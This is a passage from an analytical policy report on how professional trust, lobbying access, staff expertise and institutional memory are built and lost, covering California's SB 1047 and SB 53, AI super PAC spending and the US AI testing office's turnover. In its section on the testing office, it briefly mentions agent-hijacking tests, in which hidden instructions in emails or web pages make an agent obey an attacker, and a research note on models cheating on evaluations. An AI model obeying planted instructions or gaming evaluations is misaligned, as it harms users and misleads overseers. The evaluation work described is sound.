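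The CDC restored some of what it had lost quite quickly. In March 2020, after the first Reuters reports, its director decided to add a manager for health threats in Beijing. The CDC says the two countries' disease agencies have regularly exchanged technical information by video since early in the pandemic. Its 2026 factsheet, *China*, describes an office that still helps to train outbreak investigators and works on influenza and tuberculosis, but gives no staff numbers. The training programme belongs to China and survived the cuts, so the Americans could rejoin it.

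### Reviving old contacts

Hecker and Hu Side easily resumed their relationship. After Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, he spent much of the next two decades running workshops with Hu's colleagues on nuclear terrorism, North Korea and the security of nuclear materials. Research on ordinary professional contacts suggests that lapsed relationships commonly resume this easily.

Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011), in *Dormant Ties*, asked 224 executives on part-time business degrees in the United States and Canada to seek advice on a major work project from two people they had not communicated with for at least three years. One had to be someone they had once been close to, and the other a more distant acquaintance. The executives then rated this advice and advice from two current contacts, whom the researchers had picked at random from each executive's list. In all, 129 executives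 completed both surveys.

The old contacts were at least as useful as the current ones. Average ratings for useful knowledge were 5.70 for formerly close contacts and 5.63 for current close ones, and the advantage grew when the researchers adjusted for differences between the relationships. The executives also spent less time on the old contacts and got more unexpected ideas from them. In a second experiment, old contacts whom executives had ranked as low as tenth were about as helpful as their first choices.

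The trust ratings give a rough value for depreciation. Formerly close contacts scored 5.47, against 5.86 for current close contacts and 4.17 for current distant ones. If the old contacts had once been as close as the current ones, they had lost 0.39 of a possible 1.69 points, or 23%, over three years or more. The yearly rate is then at most

d = 1 − (1 − 0.23)^(1/3) ≈ 0.08

The study's adjusted figures imply a loss of 36%, which makes d about 0.14. Personal trust therefore fades slowly, and a few years without contact need not ruin a relationship.

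These results look too hopeful when applied to contacts across a rivalry. The executives chose whom to call, and had mostly lost touch because somebody changed jobs or moved. Levin and colleagues warn that people who broke off a relationship over a conflict may get less from reviving it. None of the executives or their contacts needed a government's permission to reconnect or risked an investigation by returning a call. *The Reconnection Process* (Rondi, Levin and De Massis, 2024), a study of professionals in northern Italy's textile industry, adds that people can handle a reconnection well or badly even in business.

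The two sides may also start with different expectations. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western officials tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese officials more often see trust as a condition for cooperating. The general's demand for a letter fits her description. The study is good evidence that two scientists can resume a friendship with little effort, as Hecker and Hu did, but it gives little reason to expect the same of their laboratories.

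### What a small dialogue costs to maintain

Two foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation, paid for the Stanford workshops. Hecker does not give the amounts, so the estimate below uses assumed prices. It covers an annual two-day meeting in a third country, with ten people from each side.

| Item | Arithmetic | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 20 people × $4,000 | $80,000 |
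| Hotels and meals | 20 people × 3 nights × $400 | $24,000 |
| Interpreters | 2 people × 3 days × $1,500 | $9,000 |
| Meeting rooms and documents | Single sum | $10,000 |
| Advance trip for organisers | 2 people × $5,000 | $10,000 |
| A half-time organiser on each side | 2 × 0.5 × $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Overheads | 15% of $283,000 | $42,000 |
| Total | | $325,000 |

A dialogue with twice as many participants, flights at $8,000 each and full-time organisers would cost about $800,000. The United States spent $30 million a year on the data centre for the last worldwide seismic test, enough to pay for about 90 of the smaller dialogues. In the exchange between the weapons laboratories, each side covered its own contribution and no American money went to China. If a dialogue followed the same rule, an American funder would pay about half.

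Maintaining a channel costs less during a suspension because nobody travels. Employing both organisers through a 15-month break, as long as the one that began in August 2022, would cost about $216,000 including overheads. They could stay in touch with participants by video where the participants' governments allowed it, and prepare an agenda for when meetings could resume.

Organisers also have to replace participants. Hu Side belonged to a generation of weapons scientists who met their American counterparts in the 1980s and 1990s, and his successors cannot take over his friendship with Hecker. The Stanford workshops therefore began to include young analysts from both countries. The workshops met in Beijing because China had severely restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013. At the prices above, bringing two young people from each side to every meeting would add about $24,000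 a year to the cost.

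## Credibility with legislators and their staff

Legislators rely on aides to draft laws, often on subjects the aides began studying only weeks before. An outside expert has credibility with these aides when they call her for advice, believe the facts she gives them, and show her draft bills while there is still time to change the text. Access is much less than credibility, and often means a single half-hour meeting. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* describes access as having little value in itself, but as a route to influence over how legislators draft and amend bills.

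Money can buy some access within weeks, but credibility usually takes longer because aides have to rely on an expert's facts several times and find them accurate. California is a useful test because one state senator tried twice to regulate the most capable AI models, with many of the same allies, and succeeded the second time.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The bill's sponsors, as California calls outside groups that help write and promote a bill, were Encode Justice (a youth-led nonprofit now called Encode), Economic Security California Action, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom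 vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models, according to Senator Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a much smaller bill. At first it only protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to a California Senate analysis. In July he added rules that drew on the experts' recommendations, as Encode AI (2025) announced. The votes below come from the California Legislature (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

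| Date in 2025 | What happened to SB 53 | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | The Senate passed the small version | 37 to 0 |
| 9 July | Wiener added rules on transparency | |
| September | Late amendments weakened the rules and penalties | |
| 12 September | The Assembly passed the bill | 45 to 7 |
| 13 September | The Senate accepted the changes | 29 to 8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signed it | |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It has no equivalent of the "kill switch" in SB 1047, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue have to disclose only an outline of their safety practices, as Gizmodo reported. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and stopped cities and counties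 from regulating frontier models themselves. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project for SB 53. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. A few days before the final votes, KQED reported that Anthropic had become the first large AI company to endorse the bill. OpenAI still preferred national rules.

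### Did the veto cost the advocates their standing?

Support in the legislature hardly changed between the two bills. In the Senate's final votes, SB 1047 passed 30 to 9 in 2024 and SB 53 passed 29 to 8 in 2025. The advocates had enough legislators in 2024 but lacked Governor Newsom's support. In 2025 they returned with recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen himself, including a critic of SB 1047. The advocates relied on these experts' credibility with him, as they had not had time to build their own.

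Newsom may instead have signed SB 53 because the industry no longer objected much to it. If so, the advocates won by asking for less, not necessarily because anyone trusted them more. The San Francisco Public Press reported critics' view that the weaker provisions left loopholes, and suggested that a similar bill in New York may have withstood lobbying better.

Each explanation probably holds for a different part of the law. The experts' report seems to have determined which subjects SB 53 covers, since the July amendments drew on it. Company lobbying probably had more influence on how strict the rules are, since the late amendments nearly all favored the companies. Within months of the veto, legislators were working with the same senator and two of the same sponsors, so the veto did not ruin the advocates' reputation. By May 2026, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had become models for bills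 in several other states, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

About 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. More money could not have shortened roughly a year of that, because California's governor decides on most bills in September and October, and a veto usually delays a law until the following autumn. The advocates used that year well because the expert group was working during it.

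### The moratorium vote in Washington

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium. Groups worried about AI risk had lobbied against it, but so had state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and musicians.

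Senators already knew the governors and attorneys general of their own states and had political reasons to listen to them. The vote against the moratorium therefore suggests that AI specialists gained from having allies with credibility in Congress, and is only weak evidence that they had it themselves. The margin also makes the victory look easier than it was. Republican negotiators were still considering a five-year version of the moratorium until the day before the vote, and many senators probably joined the majority only once it was certain to lose.

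The idea returned within a year of the lopsided vote against it, so its opponents had to keep defending the result. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

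### Advocacy groups and fellowships

Some groups did not last long enough to benefit from their work. The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023 to lobby Congress for strict safety rules, closed in 2025 after running short of money. Its staff kept any relationships they had built with aides, but the group could no longer pay them to use those contacts. Encode, by contrast, began as a youth campaign and went on to sponsor a state law. Newer groups hired people who already knew politics. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, is run by Brendan Steinhauser, a longtime political strategist.

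Fellowships are a faster way to build credibility with congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service do the same for specialists in technology, including AI. Fellows work in the office that is writing a draft, so they don't have to persuade an aide to share it. But a year is short compared with the life of a bill, and the office may lose the fellow's knowledge when the fellowship ends.

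The money behind a fellowship can also make people suspicious of the fellows. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices working on AI rules, and that the foundation had ties to AI companies. A legislator who had valued a fellow's advice could now wonder whether it was the fellow's own or the funder's.

### What lobbyists sell

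Economists have used the market for lobbyists to estimate what contacts and expertise are worth. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi assembled records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They could not see whom the lobbyists talked to, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. They counted lobbyists as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

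Lobbyists connected to a legislator tended to follow that legislator to new subjects. If the legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, those lobbyists became more likely to work on defence. Their overlap with the legislator's new issues was 17% to 77% higher than average, depending on the statistical controls. This pattern is hard to explain if lobbyists mainly sell knowledge of a subject.

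Clients also paid more for contacts than for expertise. In a sample of 191,240 reports by outside lobbying firms, clients paid 8% to 10% more per report when the team included a lobbyist connected to a politician who handled the issue, and 3% to 5% more when it included a specialist on the issue. The average payment was $63,200 per report, so a connection was worth about $5,000 to $6,300 per report, and more than $116,000 a year for a typical lobbyist.

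Expertise still had some value apart from contacts, because politicians seem more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject well. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a given politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. This is the study's most encouraging result for an AI expert without party ties.

Specialist lobbyists did not earn more when Congress became busier with their issue, and lobbyists from other fields took much of the new work. The same may now be happening in AI, where someone who has studied the subject for ten years competes with generalists who already know the committee chair. Bertrand and her co-authors suggest that connections may be valuable partly because they include trust and credibility, as well as knowledge of a politician's voters. But the study measures what clients will pay, and a campaign donation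 is a crude sign of trust, so it cannot show whether anyone believed what a lobbyist said.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the effect of a lobbyist's contacts from that of their skills by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist lost a contact in the Senate, but their knowledge of law and procedure did not change. Their revenue fell by 24% immediately and did not soon recover. The fall was larger when the senator was senior or served on powerful committees.

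*The Power of K Street*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, reports that a typical lobbyist lost $177,000 a year for at least three years after the senator they had worked for left office. An advocacy group's relationship with one legislator can likewise lose value suddenly, however well the group maintains it. Spreading the same effort over several offices would reduce the risk. But the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, so most of what they sold did not depend on one senator.

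### Does a donation get a meeting?

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) describe an experiment designed to rule out the possibility that donors might get meetings simply because they give to politicians who already agree with them. They ran it in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 House offices from one party to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived in the district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns.

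Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three similar legislators and picked one office in each group at random. CREDO told that office by email that the visitors were local campaign donors, and told the other two only that the visitors were local constituents. The emails were otherwise the same, and none gave names or claimed that the visitors had donated to that legislator.

| Who met the visitors | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
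|---|---|---|
| Legislator or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors did not get more meetings, but they met higher-ranking people. The percentages are based on small numbers, with eight offices offering donors a meeting with the legislator or chief of staff and three offering constituents the same. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although the result for meetings with legislators themselves is weaker.

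Money worked very quickly here. A few words in an email were enough to get better meetings, even though the visitors had no history with the office. But the experiment gives little evidence of whether the offices believed the visitors. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether the better meetings had any effect, and the share was the same in both groups. Several of the nine had never answered CREDO's emails.

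An AI company or a wealthy foundation's donors can expect to reach a chief of staff sooner than an unknown professor would. That access doesn't guarantee trust, and an aide who knows that a visitor gives money may check the visitor's facts more carefully. METR refuses money from AI companies because of the same worry, that financial ties make people doubt what they are told.

### Staff turnover

Advocates mostly deal with aides, who leave far more often than senators do. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on an older survey, put average staff tenure on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years. About 65% of staff planned to leave within five years, and most policy staff had one or two years of experience in Congress.

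These figures give a rough depreciation rate. If staff leave at a constant rate and stay 3.1 years on average, about 32% leave each year. Of ten aides whom an expert knows today, the number still working in Congress after four years would be

10 × (1 − 0.32)⁴ ≈ 2

To keep ten contacts, the expert would have to win over about three new aides every year. That turnover is much faster than the 8% to 14% a year at which personal trust faded in the study of executives' old contacts. The friendships may last, and an aide who moves to a federal agency or a lobbying firm may still be useful, but the new aide who takes over the AI portfolio does not know the expert.

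Staff turnover is an old problem that worsened during the pandemic. A Congressional Research Service study of House offices found that median tenure was unchanged in 13 positions between 2006 and 2016 and seemed to rise in three. Turnover in 2021 was 55% higher than in 2020. The House raised office budgets by 21% in 2022, but turnover that year was still the second worst since at least 2001, according to *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst in decades* (Hetrick, 2023).

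House offices also rely more on temporary workers. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that more than 5,750 interns worked in members' offices in 2025, and that the number of interns per staff member had doubled since 2020. Shepherd and You's *Exit Strategy* argues that aides who hope to become lobbyists show their legislative skills to future employers while they still work in Congress, and that this affects policymaking.

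### Campaign money in 2026

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates, made AI a contested campaign issue. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has major backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one Democratic and one Republican arm.

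The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. They spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on his race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without getting a candidate who shared its views. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

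Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the largest of these, in South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

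Donors' claims about their success can mislead. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake, a cryptocurrency donor network that claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that giving to safe candidates rewards loyalty and inflates the win rate.

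Money spent on safe seats cannot change who wins, but Kalla and Broockman's result suggests that it may not be wasted, because the winner learns who the donors are. White points out that the networks' power in Congress also depends on fear, and that legislators who saw well-funded candidates lose have less to fear. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A person can give a candidate at most $3,500 for a primary and $3,500 for the general election, but the candidate decides how to spend the money. Transformer calculated from official filings that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 in 302 donations by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Bores and Wiener, who was running for Congress, received the most from Anthropic's staff.

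These gifts may buy goodwill with less publicity, but they can also damage the reputations of the people they help. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of serving billionaires. Legislators who work on AI safety because they believe in it now have to explain why employees of an AI company are paying for their campaigns.

### When public opinion matters more than acquaintance

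Legislators may respond mainly to voters, in which case years of contact with aides matter little. Recent events give this view considerable support. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in September 2026, when they were under pressure to act. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

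Early advocacy can also do harm. Critics of SB 1047 portrayed its supporters as alarmists preparing for science fiction, and some legislators will remember that label longer than the supporters' arguments. A group that warns of disaster five years before the public worries could look wrong throughout that time. It may also become associated with one party. Waiting until voters care avoids both risks, and a group that starts late can hire a lobbyist who already has contacts.

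But public pressure does not determine what a law contains. Although concern about AI was high in late September 2026, the only measure Congress seemed able to pass before the election was a weak one on the electricity costs of data centres, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Voters notice their electricity bills more than the risks of frontier models. An expert already trusted by aides might get a provision on testing into a bill that voters demanded for other reasons, although SB 53 suggests that companies would then try to weaken the provision.

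California's experience also suggests that an early label may not be permanent. Wiener, Encode and Economic Security California Action all supported the bill that critics mocked in 2024, and a year later Meta praised their new one. They had changed the bill's content and tone, and let other experts make the case for it. Groups in Washington may find this harder, because Congress is more partisan than California's legislature, which one party dominates.

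### After the November midterms

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects Democratic control could bring a national AI standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will also take over the committees and the staff who draft bills. An advocate who spent two years getting to know Republican committee aides will find many of those contacts less useful, as the lobbyists did when their senators left.

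Contacts on the Republican side will still matter because President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026) expects new members to want strict rules but argues that the threat of a veto favours lighter ones. He wrote *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The campaign money has not made it easier to work with both parties, since most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan already has an author from each party, but it overrides state laws that many safety advocates helped to pass, and those advocates will have to decide whether to support it.

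## The US AI Safety Institute and the loss of institutional memory

Representative Obernolte has called for Congress to make the federal government's AI testing office a permanent part of its parent agency, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. No law currently requires the office to exist. It has had three names since November 2023 and lost two directors in 2026. Changes like these can make an organisation lose its institutional memory, the knowledge held in its staff, files and habits. Researchers have measured such losses in shipyards and aircraft factories, and the US nuclear weapons programme and Congress have each had to rebuild a capability they had let go.

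### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that has worked on measurement since 1901. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the first director in February 2024, and Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million that year. In November 2024 the institute published its first evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested with its British counterpart, UK AISI. This first result came about a year after the announcement, even though the institute had a host agency and an experienced partner.

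President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Kelly left in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. The institute was new and consisted largely of recent hires, so its supporters expected the cuts to gut it. NIST dismissed far fewer people in the end. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

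In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns as director and removed him four days later. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by MeriTalk. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over in April and resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, would become acting head and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. In November the office still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

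The office's third name came from another presidential order, which directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). By 12 October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its budget is still $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of what UK AISI receives. The same report calls the office "tiny" but gives no headcount. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

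### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI because of national security concerns. CAISI was reportedly told, among other things, to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities under other agencies. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that they had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

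The office was publishing evaluations again within weeks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, judged a model from the Chinese company Z.ai to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out. Its overall abilities were similar to those of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. An item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed.

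The interruption is hardly visible in the publication dates. Eleven weeks passed between the last evaluation before the instruction and the first one after it, which is shorter than an earlier gap of about five months. The table includes only evaluations of particular models, not guidance or research notes.

| Period | Name | Evaluations published | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to June 2025 | US AISI | 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 |
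| June 2025 to early June 2026 | CAISI | 3 | Several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June to mid-October 2026, after the instruction | CAISI | 3 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Mid-October to early December 2026 | CAISSI | 0 | |

The count comes from NIST's list of the office's publications, with two additions. It includes NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which is missing from the list, and counts both of the tests the office ran with the British in the US AISI period. The numbers are too small to show that the office became more productive. Chinese companies also released several strong models in the summer of 2026, which gave the office more to evaluate.

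The evaluations changed more in which models they covered than in number. Both US AISI evaluations covered American models, which the institute had tested before their public release. All six evaluations since the first renaming covered Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. In a simulated attack on a company network, for example, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. That report contains no conclusion about whether the American models' safeguards are good enough.

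This may explain a disagreement over the facts. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the office had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. NIST's website contradicts the general claim. The office had published three evaluations since June, and in October it released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The claim holds up better for American models. The office still tests those, and Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* describes it as a key hub for assessing what they could do in hacking or weapons development. The government may therefore be learning as much as it did in 2024 while the public learns less.

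### The administration's reasons

When Lutnick announced the first renaming, he said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told NIST's advisory committee that CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current duties, which include concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The office must also assess adversaries' systems, including any hidden backdoors, and work against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

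Judged by those duties, the office is doing its job when it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the office's focus areas.

The later changes had more practical explanations. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the office to work at the White House under science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. The reason given was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office.

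Each decision has some justification. A detailed public ranking of models by hacking ability could help a criminal choose one. An evaluator who recently worked for Anthropic, and might still own its shares, would have a conflict of interest when testing models from Anthropic or its competitors. But most people who know how to test the most capable models learned to do it at the companies that make them, so a government that rules them out will have few candidates left. The US government also appointed Burns before checking for such a conflict.

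### What the office lost and what it kept

The office lost mostly people, and ABC News mentions departures besides those of the three directors. If the three senior officials move to the White House, their knowledge will stay in the government, but new staff at the office will not be able to ask them how an earlier test worked.

Its test methods have lasted better. In January 2025 US AISI published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent obeys them. CAISI used hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models that September, for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and again on GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The method thus stayed in use after the institute was first renamed and three directors had left. Since that renaming, the office has also written down more of its methods, including guidance on the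 statistics of evaluations and a study of how to monitor models after release. In November 2026 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on measuring how much an AI model improves what a person can do, which is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

The agreements that US AISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 also survived, and CAISI kept testing both companies' models. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

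Foreign partnerships look strong too. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model, which the two offices could hardly have managed without agreed tests and people who already knew each other. The international network of testing bodies that US AISI launched in San Francisco in November 2024 still has ten members and still publishes, though it has dropped "safety" from its name. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the network, although US AISI did not take that name until seven months after the launch.

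Public trust is harder to judge. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working near the White House could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence inside the government while outsiders come to doubt what it publishes. Outsiders have no way to check its findings on American models, because those evaluations are now private.

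### How fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers have measured forgetting in factories, where experience shows up as fewer hours of labour per unit. They use the stock equation, with K as the stock of experience, d as the share of it forgotten and production in place of spending. The hours needed for each unit, H, fall as K grows:

H = A × K^(−b)

A is a constant and b measures how quickly the organisation learns. If d were zero, experience would be the total number of units ever made. Researchers can estimate d because a factory that slows down or stops should become less efficient if it is forgetting.

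In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that the American shipyards building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War each lost about a quarter of their experience every month. Staff turnover did not seem to explain the loss. Thompson (2007) used better data on the same ships in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found a much slower rate. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) found that the hours needed to build each Lockheed TriStar airliner fell at first, then rose again when Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, a pattern that a model without forgetting could not explain.

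| Study | Product | Loss per month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 25% | 3% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | 3.6% to 5.7% | 49% to 64% |
| Benkard | TriStar airliners | 4% | 61% |

Suppose each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20%, a common figure in manufacturing, which makes b about 0.32. After a year's stoppage, a factory that lost experience at Benkard's rate would need about 17% more hours per unit than before. At the rate in the first shipyard estimate, it would need about three times as many hours as before.

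Thompson's and Benkard's results agree fairly well, so 35% to 50% a year is a reasonable guess for how fast unused industrial know-how is lost. That is several times the 8% to 14% a year at which personal trust between executives faded, and slightly above the 32% of congressional staff who leave each year.

Nobody has made a similar estimate for an AI testing office, and the factory figures may not apply to one. CAISI never stopped working, so it gained experience while it was losing some. Knowledge about AI also goes out of date as the models change, even if staff remember it. A test that was hard for a model in 2024 may be uninformative in 2026. Staff can forget how to run that test with little harm, but it could be a serious loss if they forget why an earlier test gave a misleading result.

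### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme had to recover a manufacturing process. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank.

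In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and worked out a process, but the material had defects, and the agency did not succeed until 2008. These problems added about $69 million to the cost and delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year.

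Better records might not have been enough. According to an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that a modern cleaning step removed it. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role. Dierickx and Cool had described the same problem in business, where sometimes even the owner does not know which actions built an asset.

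A model may do badly on a hacking test because the tester gave it the wrong tools, or well because the answers were in its training data. Experienced testers learn to suspect these problems, partly through habits they could not easily explain. CAISI has written down some of this knowledge in a research note on how models cheat on evaluations.

Fogbank also shows that an organisation can recover lost knowledge if it has time, money and some of the original product to study, as the weapons agency did. An AI office that lost its methods just before a crisis would have the money, but not the time or an original product to study.

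### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technology experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by law in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to health care, including the 1988 study that questioned the need for CORRTEX cables at nuclear test sites. In its last years OTA had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million, more than twice what CAISSI receives now, even before adjusting for inflation. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office.

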